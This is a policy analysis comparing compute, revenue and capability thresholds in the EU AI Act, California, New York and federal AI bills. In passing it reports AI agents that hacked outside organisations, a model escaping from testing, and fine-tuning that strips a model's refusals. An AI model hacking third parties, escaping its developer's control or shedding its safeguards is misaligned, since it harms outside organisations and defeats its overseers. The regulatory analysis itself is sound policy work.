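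A general-purpose model then enters the strictest tier if it has "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3 defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. There are three ways in:

- The developer used more than 10^25 FLOP to train the model and has not persuaded the Commission to make an exception.
- Tests or other technical evidence show that the model has high-impact capabilities, whatever its compute.
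- The Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

The Act therefore normally covers a model that exceeds the compute threshold, but it can also cover one that doesn't. Suppose a developer uses distillation to match the best models with 5 × 10^24 FLOP. SB 1047's final version would have left that model out, but the EU Act covers it, and the developer must notify the Commission. However, the developer might avoid running the tests that would show how capable the model is, and those tests may also be unreliable.

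*Article 52* makes the presumption hard to rebut. A developer must show that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics, and the Commission must reject arguments that lack sufficient support. A developer might succeed if its expensive training run produced a mediocre model, but probably not if the model performs about as well as its competitors' models.

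The Act's preamble also addresses a question that Ball and Ramakrishnan raised about how to count training compute. The total includes the computing used to generate synthetic training data and to fine-tune the model before release, so developers cannot understate it by leaving these out. The preamble does not mention the computing that another company used to train a stronger model, so a developer can still stay below the threshold by distilling that model.

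The definition and the compute threshold also increasingly cover different models. The definition is relative to the best models of the time, so a model that met it in 2024 may no longer do so in 2026, although it is no less dangerous than before. The threshold is fixed, so it covers more models every year. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would soon exceed it, and that experts and EU governments wanted an update but the Commission had not committed to one. The threshold was still 10^25 in the European Commission's text of 27 July 2026.

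Changing the threshold does not require a new statute. The Commission can adopt an amendment, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object within three months, or six if they extend the period. The Commission could also add other kinds of thresholds, according to its *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). Raising the current threshold would spare developers of ordinary models, but it would also remove the presumption from some efficient models that are still capable, and the Commission would then have to find those itself.

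### Designation by the Commission

The European Commission can place a model in the strictest tier on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. It must consider the criteria in *Annex XIII* (Prighter's copy), which include the model's number of parameters, the quality or size of its dataset, its training compute, its inputs and outputs, its test results, its autonomy, the tools it can use, and its numbers of business and individual users. The Commission says autonomy or the use of tools can be decisive.

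No single number determines designation, so a developer cannot avoid it by adjusting one. However, this also means that a developer below 10^25 FLOP cannot be sure whether its model will be designated. Designation also depends on officials noticing the model. After designation, the developer must wait at least six months to request a reassessment and must give new reasons.

Annex XIII gives biological sequences as an example of a relevant type of input, but this criterion probably does not work as a data trigger for the virus-sequence model. The Commission can designate only general-purpose models, and a model that only analyses viruses does not perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The criterion could matter for a broad model that also handles genetic sequences.

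As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have designated any model below the compute threshold, so developers have no precedent for how it would use this power.

### Companies that modify a model

If a company modifies someone else's model using more than a third of the original training compute, it usually has to document only its changes. But if the original model is in the strictest tier, the company takes on all of that tier's duties, including notification, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

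Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that the fraction is only an indicator of whether the model has changed significantly. It can give odd results because the threshold depends on whether a company knows how much compute the original model took. If the original took 6 × 10^26 FLOP, a company that knows this can use up to 2 × 10^26 FLOP before crossing the threshold, which would cost about $140 million at Heim and Koessler's prices. For a company that can't find out the figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP, which would cost about $2.3 million.

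The fraction is easy to apply, and it protects the many small firms that make minor adjustments. But it measures only the size of a change, so it can miss small changes that are dangerous. Training on a few hundred examples takes a tiny share of the original compute and can be enough to remove a model's refusals to help with dangerous requests.

### South Korea's similar mix

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* describes its separate rules for generative AI, for the most advanced models and for "high-impact" systems in sensitive fields. The safety duties apply to models trained with at least 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold, and can include a risk-management plan and reports to the government, according to Cooley's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act*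 (2026). A foreign company must appoint a local representative if its annual revenue exceeds 1 trillion won (about $750 million), its AI revenue exceeds 10 billion won, or it has more than a million Korean users. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* objects that these thresholds exempt all but the largest companies. *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025), from the American think tank ITIF, had urged legislators to drop the revenue and user thresholds because a company's size does not measure its risk. That would be a good objection to using the thresholds for safety duties, but it is weaker against a duty to name a local contact, which is most useful when a company has many customers in the country.

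### Enforcement since August 2026

The text of the Act does not show how often companies will claim the exemption, or whether the systems it covers are the dangerous ones. The high-risk rules have not started, so there are no results to check. Enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, when the European Commission gained the power to demand documents, examine models, order changes and impose fines, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Commission describes technical discussions with developers as its "first tool of choice".

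It has few people to look for models that developers have not reported. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). National authorities, which will supervise most high-risk systems, are behind schedule. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reported that by March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission which office would be their contact point, a step due in August 2025.

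The Omnibus transfers some of the national authorities' work to the Commission, which will supervise systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and systems that qualify as very large platforms or search engines under the Digital Services Act. ChatGPT meets both descriptions, and the first alone would place it under the Commission's supervision whatever its user count. When a service runs on another company's model, user numbers affect who enforces the AI Act, but not which of its duties apply.

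The Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. An early compliance check, AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, reports that OpenAI had published one for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. The lab could not tell whether this broke the law. If OpenAI built Sol from Luna, it might not have to publish a separate summary for Sol, unless the two differ enough to count as different models.

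A more serious uncertainty is whether the Act covers unreleased models. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. The Commission is now investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that hacked outside organisations, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports doubts about whether the Act covers a model that escapes from testing. If it does not, a model trained with many times 10^25 FLOP could cause harm while outside the strictest tier.

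## How American state laws and federal proposals decide

California's SB 53 more clearly covers unreleased models. It applies to a company once the company starts training a large enough model, even if it never sells the model, and the biggest developers must send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on frontier AI, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) recounts. All three states decide whom to cover mainly by training compute and revenue.

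Their compute threshold, 10^26 FLOP, comes from President Biden's 2023 executive order. No model on the market had reached it then, and *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, an essay from the think tank Center for Data Innovation, argues that the figure has no strong technical basis. Most later bills kept it anyway. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the think tank CSIS, attributes the similarity of these bills partly to the same companies, researchers and advocacy groups working on one after another. It also found that the strictest state bills failed while those close to industry practice became law. The states' agreement on 10^26 is therefore better evidence of what legislators could pass than of where the threshold should be.

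### From "or" to "and" in SB 1047

California's first attempt, SB 1047, had two quite different triggers before Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. The version that the state senate passed that May covered any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and any smaller one that could be expected to perform as well as a 10^26 FLOP model from 2024. Because that comparison was fixed, the bill would have reached smaller and smaller models as training became more efficient. If developers came to need only a quarter as much computing for the same performance, it would have covered a model trained with 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

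But that protection would have required developers to predict benchmark scores before training, which is much harder than adding up a computing budget. Performance that was exceptional in 2024 would also become ordinary within a few years, so the bill would then have covered many harmless models.

After critics argued that the bill would stifle innovation, the state assembly replaced the performance condition with a requirement that training *also* cost more than $100 million at average market prices for cloud computing. Using market prices meant that a company with its own cheap chips could not report an unusually low cost. But computing has become much cheaper over time, so $100 million buys more of it each year. The smallest training run under the final version would have been the larger of

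10^26 FLOP and $100 million ÷ (price per operation)

At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, the second figure corresponds to about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP. If the price per operation fell to a quarter of that level, the figure would correspond to 5.7 × 10^26 FLOP. If efficiency also improved fourfold, as in the earlier example, the final version would start to apply at about 23 times as much compute as the May version.

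*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes the amendment as a change from guarding against covering too few models to guarding against covering too many. The May version protected better against catastrophe, because a dangerous model does not become safer when its training cost falls, and more people can then afford to build one.

The final version would have let a state agency reset the compute threshold starting in January 2027, but only the legislature could have changed the $100 million cost threshold. If the agency had lowered the compute threshold to 10^25 FLOP, models at that level would still not have been covered, because training one cost only about $7 million.

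Newsom objected in his veto message that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He warned that "Smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous". The imagined virus-sequence model is a good example, and even the May version would not have covered it, because its benchmarks measured general performance.

### The two tiers of SB 53

Newsom then commissioned *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, and a year after the veto he signed SB 53. The law attempted to carry out the report's recommendations, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for legislators, *SB 53* (2025). It has two tiers. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or started training, a broad general-purpose model with more than 10^26 FLOP. A "large frontier developer" must also have earned more than $500 million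 in the previous calendar year.

Companies in the lower tier must publish basic facts about each new model, such as its release date, languages and intended uses. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large frontier developers must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a model. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The $500 million revenue condition applies only to the heavier duties on large frontier developers, although CSIS describes it as a condition for being covered by SB 53 at all.

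Revenue therefore determines most of a developer's duties, though it can poorly reflect what the developer can afford. Suppose a new laboratory raises $2 billion, trains a model larger than any competitor's and starts selling it in March 2027. Even if it earned $3 billion that year, it would have only the lighter duties until January 2028.

According to the California Department of Technology, the compute total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good answers). The definition does not mention the computing used to generate artificial training data, which the EU counts, or the computing used to build a stronger model whose outputs a developer uses for distillation. The start-up with the health-advice chatbot appears to be outside the law even if its underlying model exceeds 10^26 FLOP, because a frontier developer must itself have used that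 much computing.

### What California dropped

The bill was broader before its last amendments. It would have started the heavier duties at $100 million in revenue and covered some foundation models below the compute threshold. It would also have let the state's attorney general change the definition of a covered developer by regulation. Under the final law, the Department of Technology can only recommend such changes to the legislature.

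The attorney general's power was limited. An earlier text that CSIS quotes would have required the attorney general to report, with a proposal, if developers that were poorly funded or well behind the leaders might create a substantial catastrophic risk. Adding those developers to the definition would have required a new statute. The power would have helped California adjust the line between large and medium-sized companies, but officials could not have used it to cover the virus-sequence laboratory.

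These changes took SB 53 further from the report it was meant to implement. The expert group had advised against relying on compute alone and wanted regulators to be able to replace a metric that stopped working. SB 53 adds a revenue threshold, but revenue is even less closely related to danger than compute is, and the state cannot change either threshold without legislation. The amendments also removed a requirement for independent audits from 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Because the remaining duties are so light, covering a harmless model by mistake places little burden on its developer, which weakens the case for having narrowed the law so much.

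### The annual review

The department must review the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The statute, in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, lists what it has to consider:

- whether a company can tell before training or releasing a model that the law will cover it
- how simple it is to determine this
- whether anyone other than the developer can verify the answer

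The department must also consult companies, academics and others, consider thresholds in federal law and international standards, and follow a federal definition where that suits the law's purposes. A new federal threshold could therefore change California's, even if Congress left state law in place. For its first review, the department accepted comments until 1 June 2026.

Last year's revenue does very well on the three listed criteria. A company knows the figure before it starts training, the calculation is fairly simple, and an accountant can check it. Training compute also does well on being known in advance and being simple to calculate. A test for dangerous abilities fails the first of these, and SB 1047's performance condition would have been weak on both.

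The criteria thus favour the measures that track danger least directly. They cover compliance cost and some kinds of gaming, but not how many dangerous models a definition misses. On coverage, the statute only requires the definition of a frontier model to be limited to foundation models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". This would rule out a recommendation to add a small, specialised model, however dangerous. The department could recommend adding a performance condition like SB 1047's for general-purpose models, but it would have to justify the extra uncertainty.

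### New York and distilled models

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Hochul signed in December 2025, originally had a trigger much like the one in SB 1047's final version. It covered models that used more than 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million in computing. It also covered models made by distillation if their computing cost at least $5 million. CSIS thinks legislators probably added the second condition because of the Chinese company DeepSeek.

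In March 2026 the state replaced both conditions with California's language. Dropping the $100 million condition extended coverage to large models that are cheap to train, and avoided the drift that would have weakened SB 1047. The other change narrowed coverage. If a company spends $6 million distilling a leading model into a much smaller one that is nearly as capable, the amended act does not cover the new model, though the original would have.

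CSIS defends the deletion by arguing that a condition naming only distillation would miss equally powerful small models made in other ways. The Center for Data Innovation lists other techniques, such as pruning, which removes parts of a model, and quantization, which stores its numbers less precisely. This is a good reason to write a condition that covers any technique, but a weak reason to delete the condition, since the amended act misses distilled models too.

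### Illinois, Massachusetts and Michigan

Illinois SB 315 uses the same definition as California but also requires independent audits. Where the definition draws the line therefore matters more, because a developer of a harmless model that falls under it would have to pay an auditor as well as publish a few documents. Whether the audits improve safety depends on their quality. Bullock (2026) warns in *Congress Should Do Something* that auditors whom developers choose and pay will compete to be undemanding, and that Illinois gave no agency explicit power to set detailed standards for them.

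A Massachusetts bill, S. 2630, also follows California and leaves outside evaluation optional. Michigan's HB 4668, which was far from approval in June 2026, would use spending instead of operations. It would cover a model that cost more than $5 million in computing if its developer had spent more than $100 million on computing for its models over the previous 12 months.

At Heim and Koessler's prices, $5 million buys about 7 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a tenth of California's threshold. The Michigan bill would therefore cover many of a large developer's smaller models, including distilled ones, without naming any technique. It would not cover a small company that distilled a leading model, because that company would not have spent $100 million. As computing became cheaper, some models would also fall below the $5 million condition, much as they would have with SB 1047's cost condition.

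CSIS suggests that Michigan replace the $5 million condition with a power to designate smaller models that turn out to be risky, as the EU can. That would let officials correct mistakes in either direction. However, they would first have to find the models, and a state has even fewer people to do that than the European Commission.

### Colorado and decisions about people

Colorado's SB26-189 applies to automated tools used in decisions about people. The Center for Data Innovation groups it with rules in California and Illinois that depend on how people use a system, regardless of how its developer built it. These rules deal with harms such as discrimination and misuse of data.

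This kind of law applies regardless of compute. It could cover a simple program that ranks job applicants, even one trained on a laptop in a minute, but it would not cover the most capable model in the world if nobody used it for such decisions. The frontier laws hardly address the applicant-ranking program. Wrongly rejecting 100,000 applicants would fall far short of the incidents SB 53 addresses, which must kill or seriously injure dozens of people or destroy $1 billion of property.

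Under an activity trigger like this, the customer also holds much of the evidence, as in New York City's hiring law. A developer may not know that an employer uses its general-purpose assistant to choose whom to interview. Colorado's approach therefore works best alongside a frontier law, and a large developer that sells hiring software could reasonably have duties under both.

### The federal bills

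In Congress, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan published a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. According to the Center for Data Innovation, it uses California's definition of a frontier model. Bullock notes that parts of its transparency section repeat SB 53 almost word for word. The draft adds licensed outside auditors and lets federal agencies write detailed rules for audits and safety reports.

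The draft would also suspend, for three years, state laws "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". The draft's own duties would apply only above 10^26 FLOP, but the word "any" could extend the suspension to smaller models. A state might then be unable to require precautions from laboratories training small models on virus sequences, even though no federal duty would replace the state's. Bullock says there is no consensus on how much the clause would block, and that a court would probably apply it beyond the three existing frontier laws. Colorado's law should be safer from suspension because it concerns what people do with a system after its release.

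Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that it was the main AI safety bill before Congress in October. By then the AI company Anthropic was circulating its own draft bill, which *Politico* had obtained and published.

Anthropic had set out the ideas behind its draft in June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Its rules would cover models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, but only if the developer earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion on AI research and development. The spending condition resembles the one Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed. It would cover the new laboratory that raised $2 billion once its research spending passed $1 billion, even if it did not yet have a year of sales.

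| Law or proposal | Status | Trigger | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, May 2024 | Senate version of a bill later vetoed | Capability, by compute or expected performance | 10^26 FLOP, or performance to match a 2024 model of that size |
| SB 1047, final | Vetoed | Capability, by compute, with a cost condition | 10^26 FLOP and $100 million in training cost |
| California SB 53 | In force | Capability, by compute, with developer size | 10^26 FLOP; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue |
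| New York RAISE Act, original | Amended in March 2026 | Capability, by compute, with a cost condition | 10^26 FLOP and $100 million, or a distilled model costing $5 million |
| New York RAISE Act, current | Enacted | As in California | As in California |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted | As in California | As in California |
| Massachusetts S. 2630 | Pending in June 2026 | As in California | As in California |
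| Michigan HB 4668 | Pending in June 2026 | Model cost and developer size | $5 million on the model and $100 million on all models in a year |
| Colorado SB26-189 | Enacted | Activity | Use in decisions about people |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft | As in California | As in California |
| Anthropic's framework | Company proposal | Capability, by compute, with developer size | 10^25 FLOP, and $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research |

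The states copied the 2023 executive order's general threshold but not its much lower threshold for models trained on biological data. California's law covers only models trained on a broad data set, so training on narrow data can exempt a model rather than trigger obligations.

### Who can stop a model

Anthropic's leaked draft also sets a much higher threshold for blocking a model. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to involve a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. In legal theory's terms, the draft uses a rule to decide which developers have regular duties and a standard to decide when the government may intervene.

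Safety advocates objected mainly to the standard. According to Stanciuc, the journalist Shakeel Hashim argued that the draft made a model much harder to block than the FRONTIER Act would and set no licensing standards for evaluators. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied that the power to halt a model is substantial and that a court should guard against its abuse. He said the figures for deaths and damage came from California law and that it was probably time to reconsider them.

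Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thinks the government should be able to stop a model first and argue in court afterwards, because some AI accidents would be irreversible. This is a strong objection to a standard that a court applies only once danger is imminent, and moving the compute threshold would not answer it. A faster court process would not help with the virus-sequence model either, because Anthropic's framework applies only to large developers.

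### The dispute over a 10^25 line

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, raised a different objection. In October he wrote that the draft would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and damage start-ups, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He returned to the subject on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive appealed for federal legislation. He pointed out that leading models use about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. He argued that the law would protect large laboratories from competition, because they could easily absorb compliance costs that small developers would struggle to meet.

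In the November appeal, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed duties that go well beyond publishing reports, including evaluators who work inside a developer and limits on how quickly AI may improve itself. A company covered by mistake would lose much more under such a law than under SB 53.

Sacks is right about the compute threshold taken alone, because a 10^25 training run cost about $7 million at 2024 prices, which a well-funded start-up can afford. Anthropic's framework addresses this with a size condition. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reported that a company spokesperson said the draft bill "represents the proposals" in that framework. Cimino called the bill a translation of the same ideas into legislative language. If the bill keeps the size condition, it exempts almost every company that people would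 normally call a start-up.

Suppose a young company with $20 million in revenue and a research budget of $300 million trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. Anthropic's proposed framework would not cover the company. California's SB 53 would, but it would impose only its lighter duties. On this point, Sacks's complaint fits SB 53 better than Anthropic's framework, even though SB 53's compute threshold is ten times as high.

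His word "eventually" is harder to dismiss, because fixed dollar figures will bring in more companies as the industry grows. These companies will not be start-ups, but they may well be harmless. A company with $50 million in AI revenue that doubles its sales every year will pass $500 million in its fourth year. Established software companies could also pass the threshold as they add AI to products they already sell. One with $600 million in AI-related revenue might spend $14 million training a 2 × 10^25 model to answer customers' questions, and the framework would cover that model even though it was far behind the leaders.

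The size condition also resolves only part of the concern about competition. It spares small firms the cost of compliance, but medium-sized companies would still spend a larger share of their revenue on it than the largest laboratories. If compliance cost $6 million a year, it would take 1% of revenue from a company earning $600 million and 0.01% from one earning $60 billion. A company just below the size threshold would have a reason to stay there.

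SB 53 counts all of a company's revenue, which is easy to check. But a law that combined total revenue with a training threshold of 10^25 operations could cover a supermarket chain that trained a modest model for its own use. Anthropic's framework avoids this by counting only AI-related revenue. Under that framework, a software company that sells an AI assistant and a spreadsheet for a single price would have to decide how much of the price to attribute to the assistant, and it could choose a low figure. A law based on the framework would need a rule for dividing such revenue.

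The size condition also makes the compute threshold matter less than the argument implies. Any company that spends $1 billion a year on AI research can easily afford a 10^25 FLOP training run, and most such companies will have done one. The choice between 10^25 and a higher number therefore mainly determines which of a large developer's models the rules cover. Suppose a leading laboratory uses what it has learned from its biggest models to build a very capable one with 2 × 10^25 FLOP. SB 53 would cover the laboratory's larger models as frontier models but not this one. Anthropic's framework would require the laboratory to test this model too.

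Congress could address most of Sacks's remaining objection by raising the dollar thresholds as the industry grows. Raising the compute threshold to 10^27 instead would do little for start-ups that are already exempt, and would free many of the largest developers' efficient models from the rules.

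## Counts of the models above a computing line

The number of models a law covers with a threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP depends on how much computing power developers use. Most leading developers keep that figure secret, so outsiders have to estimate it.

### Estimating training compute

If a developer discloses a model's size and how much data it learned from, the usual estimate is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

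A token is a word or part of a word. To predict each token, a model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters then takes about four more operations per parameter.

Suppose a model has 200 billion parameters and trains on 15 trillion tokens. Its estimated training compute is 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which would cost about $13 million at Heim and Koessler's prices. That is above the EU's threshold but less than a fifth of California's. A model of the same size would have to train on about 83 trillion tokens to reach California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

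Many models use only some of their parameters for any one token, and the formula includes only these active parameters. DeepSeek reported that its V3 model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The estimate is therefore 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, below both thresholds. Counting all the parameters by mistake would give 6 × 10^25 FLOP, well above the EU threshold.

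Outsiders sometimes know only which chips a developer used, how many, and for how long. Multiplying the number of chips by their top speed and the training time overestimates the computation used, because chips never run at top speed throughout. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) assumes that large training runs achieve between 20% and 60% of top speed. At those rates, 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips running for 53 days could perform between 0.9 × 10^25 and 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP. That range includes the EU's threshold, so the chip count and training time wouldn't be enough to tell whether the model had crossed it.

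### How many models there are

By about mid-2025, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, had found 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimated at 10^25 FLOP or more. It thought another 22 were probably below that level but could not rule them out. It searched recent releases from the leading laboratories, the top of benchmark rankings and the most popular downloadable models.

Only nine of the 33 estimates carry Epoch's "high-precision" label, and ten are speculative. When developers had disclosed too little about a language model, the researchers often estimated its compute from its benchmark scores, using models of known compute as a guide. When they tested this method on models whose compute they knew, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. For example, the method gave 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP for Qwen-2.5 72B, which had used 7.9 × 10^24, and so put the model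 on the wrong side of the EU's threshold.

Two models on the list, xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, had estimates above 10^26. The estimate for Grok-3 was 4.6 × 10^26. The estimate for Claude Opus 4 was 1.5 × 10^26, but this was a guess from a range whose low end was half of California's threshold.

For a forecast published in May 2025, Epoch's researchers projected the size of each year's largest training run from spending on chips, the chips' performance per dollar and the length of the run. They then assumed that other models would be spread out below the largest much as they had been since 2010, and counted how many would exceed each threshold.

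| Scenario | Main assumptions for 2030 | Models above 10^26 by 2027 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | Largest chip cluster costs $30 billion; 3 new models within a factor of ten of the largest | About 10 | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion; 11 models | About 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion; 56 models | About 80 | 528 |

These totals include only "notable" models, such as those that set records or attracted many users. The true number could be four times as high for models well below the frontier. Epoch counts a model and its later variants once, so DeepSeek's V3 and the reasoning model built on it are a single entry. A law that treated each release as a new model would cover more models than Epoch counts. A separate forecast, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, put the number of models above the EU's threshold at 103 to 306 by the end of 2028.

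There appears to be no comparable public count for 2026, so nobody outside the laboratories can check the forecast properly. The European Commission should be better placed, because developers must notify it when they cross 10^25. The forecast's median scenario assumes that the largest training run grows 4.6-fold every year. That assumption looked wrong, at least for a time, after Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI's GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. OpenAI had focused on post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow a model's first long pass through its data. Epoch expected the company's next flagship model to use more compute again.

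### Anthropic's disclosure

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company had released that year were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, some with considerably less, and that these included models that had advanced the frontier. He argued that much of the recent progress came from better algorithms and that a 10^26 threshold alone would miss capable models. The Chinese technology news site IT之家 reported his remarks in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

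The statement named no models and gave no totals, and "most" could mean slightly more than half. It also didn't specify which computing was counted. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, McCandlish later clarified that the figure includes post-training. That doesn't settle whether it includes the computing Anthropic used to generate artificial training data, or to train a larger model that then taught a smaller one.

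Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a reply to that post that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26 operations. If either did, Anthropic is still a frontier developer under SB 53 and must keep a safety plan. But the law requires release reports only for frontier models, so most of the year's Claude models would not need one. The law would not cover a developer at all if it reached the capability frontier without any training run above 10^26 operations.

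McCandlish was also taking part in a dispute, and the disclosure supports Anthropic's side. Four days earlier, David Sacks had attacked the company's proposed 10^25 threshold, arguing that leading models use about 10^27. There are still reasons to believe the disclosure. McCandlish acknowledged that publishing the information would help competitors, and said that the lower threshold would probably affect Anthropic more than most developers because it trains more efficiently. The company had also made a similar disclosure before. Simon Willison quotes a note in which Ethan Mollick says Anthropic told him that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. McCandlish's statement is good evidence that a model can reach the frontier below California's threshold, but it is far too vague to use in a count.

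McCandlish also blamed reliance on the 10^26 threshold for leaving the July 2026 break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face outside regulation. Mission Local reported that a California official told legislators the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. But SB 53 also sets a threshold for how serious an incident must be, and the official may have meant that one.

*California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, warned of the opposite problem, that more and more developers could cross 10^26 as computing improved. This is one reason the state reviews its definitions annually. The law can cover more models every year and still miss some of the best.

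### How capable models end up below the threshold

Estimates that Epoch AI cites suggest that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of between 1.8 and 5.3 each year. At the slower rate, an ability that needs 10^26 FLOP today would need 10^25 in just under four years. At the faster rate, that drop would take about 17 months.

Progress may have sped up since those estimates. OpenAI recently published the prediction errors of 13 of its models on code kept out of their training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis from the evaluation group METR, found that the error had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in previous years. The trend alone doesn't show whether this came from better methods or larger training runs.

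OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had roughly the same prediction error after the first stage of training, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a measure of capability and o3 scored 149. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. California and the EU both include the computing used for reinforcement learning in a model's total, but it has raised capability a great deal while adding little to that total.

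This gap may close as reinforcement learning grows large enough to push models over the threshold. Toby Ord, of the University of Oxford, argues that developers could afford the recent gains only because they had started from a very low base. The gap would remain serious in any rule that covered only the first stage. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) responds to a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist that laboratories pace themselves partly by prediction error. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, values the measure for research but points out that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning at all. Lorica explains that laboratories under such a limit would have a reason to push reinforcement learning harder, despite its own safety problems.

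Suppose a company trains a large model with a trillion active parameters on 40 trillion tokens, which takes 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP. It then distills that model into one a tenth of the size, using 10 trillion tokens. The small model's training took 6 × 10^24 FLOP by the formula, which is below both thresholds, even if the small model can do most of what the large one can.

Whether the small model is above the line can depend on whether the law counts the computing the large model uses to write its training text. Writing a token takes about two operations per active parameter, so the large model would need 2 × 10^25 FLOP to write all 10 trillion tokens, more than three times as much as training the small model on them. The EU counts computing used to generate training data, so the small model would be above the EU's threshold. But if the large model wrote only 100 billion tokens and the rest was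 ordinary text, this would add 2 × 10^23 FLOP, and the small model would stay below the threshold.

*Building on existing models.* Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which anyone can download, took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train. A company that used another 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to improve it would not take on a model-maker's duties, because that is just under the threshold in the Commission's guidelines, one-third of the original model's training compute. A new model trained with the same 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP would fall in the strictest tier, even though it would almost certainly be weaker than the improved Llama.

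The computing that a reasoning model uses to work out an answer counts towards neither threshold. Using benchmark data from OpenAI's reasoning models, Ord found that matching the improvement from 100 times as much computing at answer time would typically take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. A developer that had used 10^22 FLOP for reinforcement learning would need 10^26 FLOP, California's entire threshold, to get that improvement through training, but could get it at answer time without adding to the training total.

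The developer or its customers must pay for the extra computing for every answer, which limits how widely they can use it. But a model with 200 billion active parameters uses only about 4 × 10^16 FLOP to write 100,000 tokens of reasoning, which would cost about three cents at Heim and Koessler's prices. Running a model is usually less efficient than training one, but somebody who wanted help with one attack could still afford it. The total computing used for all answers would not be a useful number for legislators either, because it would mostly measure a model's popularity. About 2.5 billion answers of that length would use 10^26 FLOP.

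Compute can also overstate a model's ability. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Grok 4 was trained on more data than any earlier model, but reviewers did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. The article suggests xAI may have lacked its rivals' better algorithms.

### Fixed and moving thresholds

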